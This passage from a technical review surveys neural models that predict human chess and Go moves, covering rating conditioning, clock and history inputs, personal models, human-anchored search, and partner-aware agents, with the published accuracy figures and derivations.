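| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, nearest rating | 92 million (nine networks) | 51.6% |

Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored higher than both earlier Maia models, although OpenAI didn't build it to imitate chess players. The medium Maia-3 scores 4.6 points higher than Maia-2 with the same number of parameters, so size does not explain the ranking.

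Even here the conditions are not equal. Maia-2 was trained on rapid games, which are longer than blitz games, while Maia-3 was trained on blitz. *UniMaia* reports that a blitz version of Maia-2 scored 52.3 percent on games from the same benchmark, compared with 50.4 percent for the original Maia. That is a lead of 1.9 points, instead of the 0.4 in the table. Monroe and colleagues also list the original Maia as using no past moves, although it used them in 2020.

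Maia-3 improves on Allie most for strong players, by up to 5 points. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50 percent, and larger networks help little. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so most of the remaining error comes from the players' own randomness. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons behind their moves are harder to learn. If this is right, better networks will mainly help imitate strong players, and predicting beginners more accurately will require additional information about the person or the situation.

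### What past moves add

The current position contains almost everything needed to find the best move. Tang and colleagues therefore gave Maia-2 no past moves, judging that these have little influence on people's choices. This sped up training and let the model predict moves in puzzles, which have no preceding game.

Later results suggest that Maia-2 lost some accuracy by leaving out the past moves. In Monroe and colleagues' tests, the small Maia-3 scored 54.0 percent with only the current position and 55.4 percent when also given the seven positions before it. The earlier positions therefore account for about 1.4 of the 3.4 points by which the small Maia-3 leads Maia-2. The other 2 points come from the new design and the different training games, and nobody has separated their effects.

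*Otter* (August 2026) reports a much larger effect. Given only the board and the ratings, the model matched 47.6 percent of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9 percent, and then adding the clock raised it to 55.2 percent. The paper concludes that the lack of game history is the main limitation of models given only the position.

The Maia-3 results count against this conclusion, since a small network without history reached 54.0 percent. *Otter*'s position-only version scored 5.6 points below the published score of Maia-2, and a weak model has more to gain from extra information. *Otter*'s test also includes the first ten half-moves, which the Maia tests leave out. History and clock together added 12.6 points in those moves. They still added 6.5 points in the middle of the game, so the opening does not fully explain the gain.

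*Otter*'s claim to beat Maia-2 by 2 points is no better supported. The figure for Maia-2 comes from its own paper, which tested on games from December 2019 and left out the opening moves, while *Otter* tested on rapid games from February 2025 and included them. Both models would need to be run on the same positions to tell which is better.

Past moves may help because they reveal something about the player. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, trained seven simple models, one per skill group. Each model predicts the next move from the previous four, without any information about the board. The researchers guessed the level of a game by finding which model gave its moves the highest probability. Using the first 16 half-moves, this method identified the right group in 31.7 percent of games, compared with 14.3 percent for random guessing.

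Maia-3 already receives the ratings as input, so the move history must add other information, such as how well someone is playing today, what plan they are following, or which piece the opponent has just moved. Most of this information seems to come from recent moves, since cutting *Otter*'s history from 20 moves to 5 lowered its score by only 1.2 points. History improved Maia-3's predictions most at low ratings, but it helped *Otter* almost equally at every level.

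### What the clock adds

People play worse when they are short of time, but the Maia models had no information about the clock and were trained without moves made in severe time trouble. A model without clock information has to learn one average way of playing for everyone with a given rating and position, however much time they have.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026) provides the best-controlled test of what clock information contributes. The researchers trained two networks with the medium Maia-3 design on the same games. One received four extra tokens describing the time allowed for the game, each player's remaining time and the pace of the last eight half-moves. The other received zeros in their place.

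Giving the network the clock time raised accuracy by only 0.73 points overall, from 55.46 to 56.19 percent. When players had less than 5 percent of their starting time left, the gain was 2.45 points. Three further pairs of networks, trained for a quarter as long, showed the same pattern. *Otter*'s gain of 2.4 points from the clock is more than three times the overall gain here, even though its games were slower. The 0.73-point gain is probably the better guide, because it comes from a stronger model and the researchers replicated it.

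Positions that arise late in a tense game may be harder, so a higher blunder rate in time trouble does not by itself show that a model uses the clock. The researchers therefore kept the positions fixed and changed only the clock. In positions where people had less than 5 percent of their time left, they blundered on 11.6 percent of moves. The model with the correct clock blundered in 11.4 percent of these positions, and the one without a clock in 9.5 percent. When the researchers told the model with the clock that there was plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 percent.

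They also tested Maia-3 against a large clock-aware model on games from May 2026, which neither had seen in training:

| Positions from May 2026 | Maia-3 | With clock |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz, with Maia-3's usual exclusions | 57.46% | 57.88% |
| All blitz positions | 57.04% | 57.60% |
| All positions, including faster and slower games | 55.45% | 56.79% |

The first row shows that Maia-3 remains accurate on new games. The last row shows how much a model's score depends on which moves a test leaves out. Part of the clock-aware model's advantage in that row could come from training on very fast games, which Maia-3's training data did not include. In severe time trouble, the clock-aware model led by 4.9 points, and 4.3 of these disappeared when the researchers replaced each position's clock data with another position's. Most of its lead in time trouble therefore depends on the clock.

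Clock information also improves predictions of how long people think. With under 5 percent of their time left, people moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The medium model with clock information predicted 1.3 seconds and the one without it predicted 3.1 seconds, so an opponent that timed its moves with the second model would move more slowly than a person when short of time.

### Describing the player in words

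A rating is a narrow description of a player. *UniMaia* (May 2026) describes a way to set the level with a written prompt, which can also name an opening or a type of player. The system starts from a strong network trained for Leela and leaves its parameters unchanged. Next to each layer, the researchers placed a second one that combines the position with the prompt and produces a correction. If **h** is the output of a layer B and **r** the correction, then

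**h**ₙ = Bₙ(**h**ₙ₋₁ + **r**ₙ₋₁)

All corrections are zero at the start of training, so the system at first plays exactly like the original network and gradually learns to play differently.

The original network matched 41.3 percent of human moves in games from the Allie benchmark. With the corrections, accuracy rose to 55.5 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for Allie in the same evaluation. The corrections required about 67 million half-moves of training data, while Maia-2 was trained on over 9 billion positions. On a test with written instructions, UniMaia matched 55.9 percent of moves and Allie 53.9 percent, but the instructions could contain information that Allie did not receive, such as the name of the opening.

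This flexibility has drawbacks. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can noticeably change how the system plays. Its play also becomes stronger again when the requested rating is far below those in its training games, probably because the unchanged underlying network is still biased toward good moves. Requesting a rating of 300 to simulate a complete beginner may therefore produce stronger play than intended.

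### Models of one person

Two players with the same rating can play quite differently, and a model trained on one person's games can learn the difference. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) built personal models by training a Maia model of players in general further on a single player's games. These models were generally 4 to 5 percent more accurate at predicting their own player's moves than other people's.

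Personal models make it possible to recognise people by how they play. Given games by an unknown player, the researchers guessed who it was by finding which of 400 personal models best predicted the moves. The guess was right 98.3 percent of the time when they used all the moves from 100 games. When they used 10 games, and only the moves after the 30th half-move, it was right 11 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent expected from chance. Further analysis suggested that a player's mistakes are more distinctive than their good moves.

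A small advantage per move is enough when there are many moves. A player makes about 40 usable decisions per game, so 100 games give roughly 4,000. Chance then typically shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.25/4,000), so an advantage of 4 or 5 points stands out clearly. Ten games without their openings might leave 200 decisions. Chance then typically shifts the accuracy by about 3.5 points, and one of the 399 other models will often do better than the right one.

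*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) describes a method that avoids training a new model for every person, which is slow. A network turns a player's sequences of moves into a vector and learns to place games by the same person close together. The opening revealed the most about who was playing, so two accounts belonging to the same person would be harder to link if that person played different openings on each.

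The paper acknowledges that people who play under a pseudonym may expect to stay anonymous, without knowing how much their moves reveal about who they are. Anyone can download the games from Lichess, and someone who also has a few games under a person's real name could use the same method to look for that person's other accounts. The approach is not specific to chess, because it only requires records of many decisions by each person, but it is not clear in advance which other kinds of record are equally revealing.

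Imitating a person takes more data than recognising one, and few people have played the 5,000 or so games that continued training requires. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, an extension of Maia-2 that needs far fewer. Sogliuzzo and colleagues explain that Maia4All replaces the embedding for a rating group with one for an individual. The model first learns embeddings for a pool of "prototype" players, using about 2,500 games from each. A second network then matches a new player to these prototypes to get a starting embedding, and a little further training adjusts it to the new player's games.

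With about 2,500 games from a new player, Maia4All was over 2.5 points more accurate than Maia. With 20 games, the gain was over 1.9 points, about three quarters as large. Some of the gain may not come from adapting to the individual player, because Maia4All builds on Maia-2, which already predicts players in general better than the original Maia does.

Maia4All makes personal practice opponents and coaching tools much more feasible. It also worsens the privacy problem, because 20 public games are now enough to build a rough imitation of someone without their consent.

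### What the rating changes inside Maia-2

Maia-2 plays worse when it is given a low rating. The experiments by Jiao and colleagues described earlier suggest that it chooses worse moves even though it represents the position as well as before. In those experiments, simple classifiers could read chess concepts from the model's internal state equally well at every rating.

These classifiers are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the internal state. Each of the 172 probes detects one concept, such as whether the piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, because half of the examples for each probe contained the concept.

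The probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest, so the information is stored in nearly the same form at every level.

Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. Its convolutional layers process the board before the ratings have any influence, and each later attention step adds to their output rather than replacing it. A simple fact about the board, such as an undefended piece, could easily be preserved through these steps. Maia-3 receives the ratings at its first layer, so the same might not be true of that model.

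A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model could use it to choose a better move, so Jiao and colleagues also retrained the final layer separately for each concept. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The share of moves that ignored the concept, for example by leaving a threatened piece undefended, fell from 93.7 to 4.1 percent.

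The researchers also trained the new layer on states from the highest rating only, to check whether it had simply learned the right answers for low-rated states. When they applied it to the lowest band, it still found the best move in 80.0 percent of positions. Training a layer for one concept did not make the model a better player in general. In positions that involved other concepts, the model with that layer did worse than the original at all but the lowest ratings.

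In another experiment, they changed no parameters and amplified the parts of the internal state most closely associated with a concept. The share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified randomly chosen parts. The effect was weaker, but it shows that the model can play better without learning anything new.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that the rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses its knowledge of these concepts, but they do not show where in the network this happens. Retraining the final layer repairs most of the blunders, but their original cause must lie earlier, because that layer is the same for all ratings and does not take the rating as a direct input. The 1.15 million positions are also limited to those where Maia-2 finds the best move at a high rating. In positions it never solves, the knowledge may be missing.

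These results suggest that such a model can be misleading as a simulated novice. Suppose a teacher wants to test a lesson on spotting threatened pieces before giving it to beginners. Maia-2 at a low rating misses the threats, so it looks like a suitable test pupil. But it already represents them internally, and a small adjustment makes it act on them. A beginner who has never learned to see these threats would need much more practice, so the test would make the lesson look far more effective than it is. Some real beginners may be closer to Maia-2, since people also overlook threats that they would recognise if someone pointed them out. The experiments do not show how common this is, because they examined only the model, and matching a beginner's moves does not reveal whether the beginner could recognise the threats.

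## Adding search to match strong players

Human-imitation models of strong players tend to be weaker than the players they imitate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the Maia network for players rated 1,900 to 1,999 is clearly weaker than those players, except in the fastest games. Networks for higher rating groups are stronger than those for lower ones, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between the players themselves. In Go, networks trained on top players' games had not passed the middle of the expert range on online servers.

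This is probably because strong players plan ahead. A player may like a capture at first, then see that it loses a piece three moves later and play something else. A network without search has to estimate the result of that calculation from the current position alone.

Even rare failures of this kind make a model much weaker. Suppose a strong player makes a serious mistake on 1 percent of moves and a model of that player does so on 3 percent. Over 40 moves, the player would avoid serious mistakes in 67 percent of games and the model in only 30 percent. Yet the extra mistakes lower the model's move-matching accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most.

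By contrast, a model trained on weak players' games can beat those players if it nearly always plays its top-ranked move, because each player makes different mistakes and the mistakes average out.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search, the obvious way to match strong players, made Maia's predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues point out that this test used a standard engine's search settings. With settings that keep the search closer to human play, they improved both the predictions and the strength of the same networks.

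### Tree search with a human prior

Their method for chess and Go is Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses. It needs a policy τ and a value estimate for each position, and Jacob and colleagues took both from a network trained on human games. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps, and each repetition is called a rollout:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score, then the opponent's reply with the highest score, and so on until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
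2. Add that position, and use the network to estimate its value and the probabilities of the moves available there.
3. Go back along the path. For every move on it, update Q(a), the average value found after that move for the player who made it, and add one to its visit count N(a).

The score in the first step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position and c is a constant that the researcher sets. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second favours moves that people often play, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. After the last rollout, the program plays the most visited move or picks one at random in proportion to the visits.

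Suppose people choose between two moves, playing the first 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, and the search puts their values at 0.50 and 0.60. With c = 2, after 14 visits to the first move and 6 to the second, the scores are

first move: 0.50 + 2 × 0.7 × √20 / 15 = 0.92

second move: 0.60 + 2 × 0.3 × √20 / 7 = 0.98

so the second move gets the next visit. If the values stay the same, the second move ends up with 38 percent of the visits after 50 rollouts and 63 percent after 800. The search therefore starts near the human probabilities and moves away from them as evidence builds up. A move that people play once in a thousand games gets a bonus of only 0.014 after 50 rollouts, so a short search will usually ignore it, even if it is the best move on the board.

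### The penalty for leaving human play

The selection formula was designed by trial and error, but it has a precise interpretation. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π)

The sum is the expected value of playing according to π. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

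KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The search thus looks for high value but pays a penalty for departing from the human-imitation model τ, which Jacob and colleagues call the anchor policy. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c√N / (M + N)

where M is the number of available moves. Once N is much larger than M, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on its values and less on the anchor.

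Jacob and colleagues print this objective with a plus sign before the penalty and a λ that grows with √N. Both appear to be slips. A plus sign would reward the search for moving away from human play, but their text describes a pull towards it. The derivation by Grill and colleagues has a minus sign and a λ that shrinks as N grows.

The solution takes a simpler form if the two policies in the penalty change places. The task is then to maximise

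Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier μ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ − μ = 0

Since λ and μ are the same for every move, log(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant. Therefore

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ) over all moves b. The objective is concave, so this is its maximum. The policy starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the move's value. An advantage of λ in value multiplies a move's odds by e, or about 2.7.

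In the example with two moves, the odds of the second against the first are (0.3/0.7) × exp(0.10/λ). The table gives the second move's probability under this rule and under the penalty that tree search implies:

| λ | Penalty KL(π‖τ) | Penalty KL(τ‖π), as in tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 0.87 |

With a large λ the policy hardly moves from the human 0.30, and with a small one it nearly always plays the better move. The direction of the divergence matters only when λ is small. For tree search, the exact solution is

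π(a) = λτ(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this formula, a bad move loses probability in inverse proportion to its cost, whereas under the exponential rule it loses probability exponentially.

Blunder rates can differ greatly between the two. Suppose people play a sound move 90 percent of the time and a blunder that loses 0.5 in value 10 percent of the time. With λ = 0.05, the tree-search solution plays the blunder about once in 110 tries, and the exponential rule about once in 200,000. A model meant to reproduce occasional human blunders would therefore do better with the tree-search penalty at this λ.

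If the anchor policy is uniform, τ is the same for every move and cancels out, leaving

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/λ)

Behavioural economists call this the logit quantal response rule. It describes people who make large mistakes less often than small ones. With λ = 0.1, the rule gives the second move in the example a probability of 0.73, because it does not account for people's preference for the first.

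The rule also treats all equally bad mistakes alike. In the opening described earlier, where a beginner attacks the queen with a pawn and loses a rook, the rule would make that pawn push as likely as any other move that loses a rook. A human anchor adds the information that this mistake is tempting.

### Gains in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues added a search of only 50 rollouts to three of the Maia networks and to a Go network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows the share of human moves that each predicted correctly. Each Maia network predicts players in its own rating group. A smaller c means a weaker pull towards the anchor.

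| Network | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1,100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1,500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1,900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search helped more at higher ratings. The largest gain was 1.1 points for 1,900-rated players but only 0.2 for 1,100-rated ones, barely above the standard error of about 0.1. The best value of c was also lower for the stronger players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. With c at 0.5, search lowered accuracy for all four networks, and by far the most for the weakest players. This supports Jacob and colleagues' explanation of why the earlier test with Maia failed.

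Search improved each Maia network's predictions even more when the network predicted players rated above its own group. A short search therefore seems to change a network's choices in some of the same ways that added skill changes people's choices.

Search improved the predicted probabilities as well as the top-ranked moves. For 1,900-rated players, log-loss fell from 1.440 to 1.418 at the best setting. Raw visit counts are too coarse for measuring log-loss. With 50 rollouts, the smallest nonzero probability is 2 percent, and a move with no visits would give an infinite log-loss if a person played it. Jacob and colleagues therefore adjusted the search policy before calculating log-loss, using the analysis by Grill and colleagues.

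Search also made the networks much stronger. In 1,000-game matches against the same network without search, some versions won over 90 percent of games while still predicting people's moves better than that network did. By Elo's formula, a 90 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, which is about as much strength as the network seemed to lack. However, none of these matches involved people, so they do not show that Maia with search plays at the level of a 1,900-rated person.

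### Games with simultaneous moves

Tree search assumes that players move in turn and can see the whole position. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. The value of an order depends on what the other players order that turn. Opponents can also exploit a predictable player, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a good policy may have to be random.

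Programs for such games often use regret minimisation, in which simulated players repeatedly adjust their policies to one another. In Hedge, one such method, each player draws an action from its current policy in every round. It then calculates what each of its possible actions would have scored against the others' choices, and gives exponentially more weight to actions with higher total scores so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

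Jacob and colleagues added a human anchor to this method and called the result piKL-hedge. In round t, a player chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp( (η S(a) + tλη log τ(a)) / (1 + tλη) )

Here S(a) is the total payoff action a would have earned so far, and η sets the speed of learning. After many rounds the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and S(a)/t is the average payoff Q(a). The exponent then approaches Q(a)/λ + log τ(a), which gives the rule derived above, τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). But Q now depends on the other players, who are adjusting their policies in the same way. If every player's anchor is uniform, the method leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player follows the logit rule given how the others play.

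Jacob and colleagues proved that the average policy's divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ in the long run, where D is the range of possible payoffs. They also proved that in a two-player zero-sum game, neither player could gain more than λβ by switching to another policy, where β = ln(1/p) and p is the anchor's smallest probability. If p is 1 percent, β is 4.6. A player could then gain at most 0.005 with λ = 0.001, but up to 0.46 with λ = 0.1, which is a weak guarantee if payoffs run from 0 to 1. Diplomacy has seven players, so the second guarantee does not cover it, and the evidence for the method there comes from experiments.

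The experiments used the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk. For each player, the agent considered up to 30 of the actions that were most likely under a human-imitation model, and used a value network trained on human games to evaluate the results one turn ahead. Jacob and colleagues had one such agent play against six copies of the imitation model and measured its average score. They also tested how well the agent predicted people's orders in 226 recorded games.

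With λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted people's moves about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy. Agents trained by self-play reinforcement learning predicted people's moves poorly, with accuracies of 29.1 and 37.8 percent. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the imitation model's accuracy at any setting.

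A penalty can raise an agent's score in a game with more than two players, because a policy that is good against one group of opponents can be poor against another. An anchor keeps the agent close to how people play, which helps if the other players play like people. The evidence is modest. In games with a mixture of eight agents, piKL-hedge scored 32.9 percent and the best search without an anchor scored 31.3 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Bakhtin and colleagues later extended the approach and tested it in games with people.

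In the cooperative card game Hanabi, a similar penalty greatly improved the imitation model's score, while predictions of human moves stayed as accurate or became slightly more accurate.

### Allie and the time people take to think

A search with a fixed number of rollouts uses as many on an obvious recapture as on the hardest decision of the game. People think longer about some moves than others, and Zhang and colleagues built Allie to vary its search in the same way.

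Allie receives a game only as a sequence of moves, so it has to work out the board position itself. Its vocabulary has 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting square and a destination, plus a token for resignation. The sequence begins with the time limit and both players' ratings. Allie encodes each rating by mixing a "weak" and a "strong" embedding, as Maia-3 later did.

Zhang and colleagues started from the parameters of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained the network on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022. It learned the rules only from these games. The move it ranked highest was legal in practically all positions from human games, and in 96.6 percent of positions from randomly generated games with the king in check.

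The network has three outputs, called heads. One gives a probability for each move, one predicts how many seconds a person would think, and one predicts the result of the game. Training minimises the sum, over all moves, of

−log p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

where m is the move the person played, t the time they took and v the final result (−1, 0 or 1), while t̂ and v̂ are the predictions. Compared with AlphaZero's loss, the thinking time is new, and the move to predict comes from a person instead of a search.

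Allie's value head learns from the results of human games, so it estimates how a game between these players will end, not how it would end with perfect play. Its estimates correlated with the actual results about as well as Stockfish's did after it searched a million positions. They correlated slightly better at some stages of the game, perhaps because Allie, unlike Stockfish, receives the players' ratings.

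When choosing a move, Allie can run a tree search guided by its own move probabilities and values. The number of rollouts is the predicted human thinking time multiplied by a constant, rounded down. Zhang and colleagues set the constant so that the average was 50 rollouts. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, for example, Allie would use 20 rollouts for a move it predicts will take a person 2 seconds and 200 for one it predicts will take 20. Because the search stops after a set number of rollouts, not a set time, Allie's play does not depend on the speed of the computer.

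Search raised Allie's overall accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and the gain came at ratings of about 2,300 and above. Using 50 rollouts for every move gave practically the same accuracy, so these tests provide no evidence that varying the amount of search improves prediction. Varying it did help in Allie's games with people, where the adaptive version came much closer to the strength of its strongest opponents.

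Jacob and colleagues had found clear gains from search for players rated only 1,900. Even without search, Allie predicts moves much better than Maia, so it may already recognise many of the tactics that a short search would find. If so, the rating at which search starts to help depends on the network as well as the players. Better networks have also improved prediction more than search has, at least over most of the rating range. Maia-3, which uses no search, beats Allie on the same test positions.

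### Correcting a human model with an engine

Allie's search relies on values learned from human games. In *Matilda* (July 2026), Jason Carlson instead takes the values from a chess engine and lets a small network learn how much they matter to people. The system, also called Matilda, works as follows:

1. Maia-3, whose parameters stay fixed, proposes its 16 most likely moves. These include the move actually played in 99.7 percent of positions, even for players rated above 3,000.
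2. Stockfish scores each of the 16.
3. A network with 1.7 million parameters compares the candidates and produces a correction δ(a) for each, and Matilda's probabilities are proportional to τ(a) exp(δ(a)).

This has the same form as the KL-penalised policy, with δ(a) in place of Q(a)/λ. The earlier methods assume that people respond to a given difference in value in the same way throughout a position. Matilda can learn from human games that people respond strongly to some differences and overlook others. All corrections are zero at the start of training, so Matilda begins as an exact copy of Maia-3.

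The table shows how much Matilda lowered Maia-3's log-loss in blitz games. The last column comes from a smaller experiment, which included some slower games and compared two versions that differed only in whether they had engine scores.

| Players' rating | Matilda's gain over Maia-3 | Gain from engine scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700–2,800 | 0.4% | not tested |
| 2,800–2,900 | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 2,900–3,000 | 11.6% | 5.1% |
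| 3,000 and above | 18.5% | 9.6% |

For the highest group, accuracy in blitz rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. The version without engine scores had a log-loss only about half a percent lower than Maia-3's, so extra training on strong players does not explain the gains in the smaller experiment. Replacing Stockfish with the Leela engine gave similar results up to 3,000.

Below a rating of 2,800, Stockfish had scored only positions from the slower rapid games, so Matilda had no engine scores for the blitz positions. The sudden gain from search at 2,800 in the first column therefore doesn't show whether engine scores would help predict players rated 2,500 or 2,700. The growing gains from 2,800 upwards are better evidence that search matters more for stronger players.

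Carlson argues that the engine scores capture the players' own calculation. When Maia-3's favourite move was at least one pawn worse than the engine's best, players rated 3,000 and above avoided it 83 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 35 percent. The paper also reports that the engine scores improved predictions by 41 percent where players avoided such a mistake by choosing the engine's top move. That figure is less convincing, because any model that favours engine moves will do well when tested only on positions where the player chose one. Where players avoided the mistake with a different move, the engine scores made predictions 3.8 percent worse.

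Cheating is another possible explanation. Accounts that Lichess had labelled as engines or flagged for breaking its rules made up at least 76 percent of the raw data for players rated 3,000 and above. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players in that group's test data. If some of these players used engines undetected, engine scores would predict their moves because engines had chosen them.

Carlson also tested whether a program can predict which positions will benefit from search. Simple formulas estimated the benefit from features such as the rating, the clock and the shape of Maia-3's probabilities. Choosing positions this way captured 82 percent of the gain from searching every position, with half the computation. Choosing them without regard to the expected benefit would capture 51 percent. Allie uses predicted thinking time for the same purpose, but nobody has compared the two directly.

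### KataGo's human network for Go

David Wu, who ran the chess and Go experiments for Jacob and colleagues, also develops KataGo, a free Go program that can beat top professionals. In July 2024 he added a second network, trained to predict human moves. Go ranks run from double-digit kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 9 dan. According to the announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set the network to a range of ranks, or to professional play in a given year as far back as 1800. For example, its predictions of whether professionals will invade a corner early change sharply across 2017 and 2018, because early invasions became more common after AlphaZero.

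In one position from the release notes, the network predicts that a 20-kyu player will simply follow the opponent's last move, a 1-dan player will attack the opponent's loose formation, and a 9-dan player will play at the formation's exact weak point. KataGo's analysis rates that last move as one of the best. The notes compare the network to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and warn that it is less accurate for high dan players, who can read far ahead.

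KataGo can therefore combine the human network with its ordinary network and search. Version 1.15.3 includes example settings for very strong, "possibly mildly-superhuman" play that keeps some human style. The release notes give no measurements of how human that play is.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also suggests using the human network in game reviews, to choose which mistakes a player should study. If two mistakes are equally bad, the one that players of that rank usually avoid is more worth reviewing than one that even somewhat stronger players would make. In reply to the announcement, some Go players worried that human-like play would make cheating harder to detect. Wu answered that human-like programs of fairly high amateur strength had existed since about 2013, and that it was already hard to tell from the moves alone when someone consults a program only occasionally.

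Carlson repeated the Matilda experiment in Go with KataGo's human network, again comparing versions with and without search scores. The scores lowered log-loss on professionals' moves by 2.2 percent in games from 2025 and by 1.8 percent in games from 2014 and 2015. The earlier games were played before Go programs could beat top professionals, so those players could not have been copying a superhuman program. This makes it more plausible that search scores help predict strong players' moves because the players themselves calculate.

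For amateurs of 5 dan and above, the search scores made no measurable difference. This would fit the pattern in chess, where search helps most with the strongest players. However, the search scored every candidate move in the professional games but only about a third of them in the amateur games, so part of the contrast may come from the model having less information about the amateurs' options.

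## Choosing moves that a weaker partner can follow

A model of human play can also help a strong program choose moves when a weaker partner will make some of the later ones. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) built chess programs for this situation. They call a strong agent skill-compatible if it does well alongside much weaker partners, which in practice means leaving them positions they can handle.

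### Two team versions of chess

Ordinary chess has no partners, so Hamade and colleagues used two versions in which each side is a team of a strong chess engine and a weaker Maia network, which imitates human players of a given rating. In one version, a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it. In the other, a popular variant called hand and brain, the engine is the "brain" and names a type of piece, and Maia is the "hand" and chooses a move with a piece of that type.

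Suppose the strong partner in the coin-flip version is choosing between two moves. Move A wins 90 percent of the time if the team finds the right follow-up and 30 percent otherwise. The strong partner always finds it, but the weak partner does so only 20 percent of the time. Move B wins 70 percent of the time with the right follow-up and 65 percent without it, and the weak partner finds it 80 percent of the time. With a fair coin, the team's chances of winning are

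A: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 0.66

B: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.65) = 0.695

A strong player alone should choose A, since 90 percent is higher than 70. In the team, B is better by 3.5 percentage points, but A would be better again if the coin gave the strong partner more than about a 57 percent chance of making the next move.

The example looks only one move ahead, but the weak partner will keep getting turns until the game ends. The 90 and 70 percent must therefore already allow for the partner's later mistakes. If Q(a) is the team's chance of winning after move a, and π(a) is the probability that the weak partner plays a, then the value of a position in which the team is about to flip the coin is

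V = ½ max Q(a) + ½ Σ π(a) Q(a)

An ordinary engine in effect uses only the maximum, because it assumes strong play on every turn.

In hand and brain, the strong partner never moves a piece. Chess.com's guide *Hand And Brain* gives an example in which the brain should say "queen", because two queen moves give checkmate. A third queen move gives stalemate, which is a draw, and the brain can't prevent the hand from choosing it. The value of naming a piece type is an average over the moves the hand might then make:

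value of a piece type = Σ P(move | piece type) × Q(move)

Suppose a Maia network gives a brilliant knight move a probability of 6 percent and a careless one 14 percent, and these are the only legal knight moves. Once the brain says "knight", the probabilities become 30 and 70 percent. If the brilliant move wins 90 percent of the time and the careless one 50 percent, calling "knight" wins 62 percent of the time. If the only legal bishop move wins 70 percent of the time, "bishop" is the better call, even though the best move is with the knight.

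### Three ways to allow for the partner

Hamade and colleagues built three skill-compatible agents and compared them with Leela, the AlphaZero-style engine. One agent searches possible continuations much as Leela does, but predicts the weak player's moves using that player's own model, so it can detect when a promising line depends on a move its partner is unlikely to find.

Another agent calculates an expectation over who moves next, as in the coin-flip example. It trades some of the depth of an ordinary search for a more accurate picture of the next few moves.

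The remaining agent learns from experience. Hamade and colleagues retrained its network on games played in mixed teams. Moves that left the weak partner in trouble tended to lose, so the network became less likely to choose them. Because the network has already adjusted to the partner's habits, the agent doesn't have to calculate what its partner will do. However, a new kind of partner may require new training, whereas the other two agents could use a different model.

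### Better in a team, worse alone

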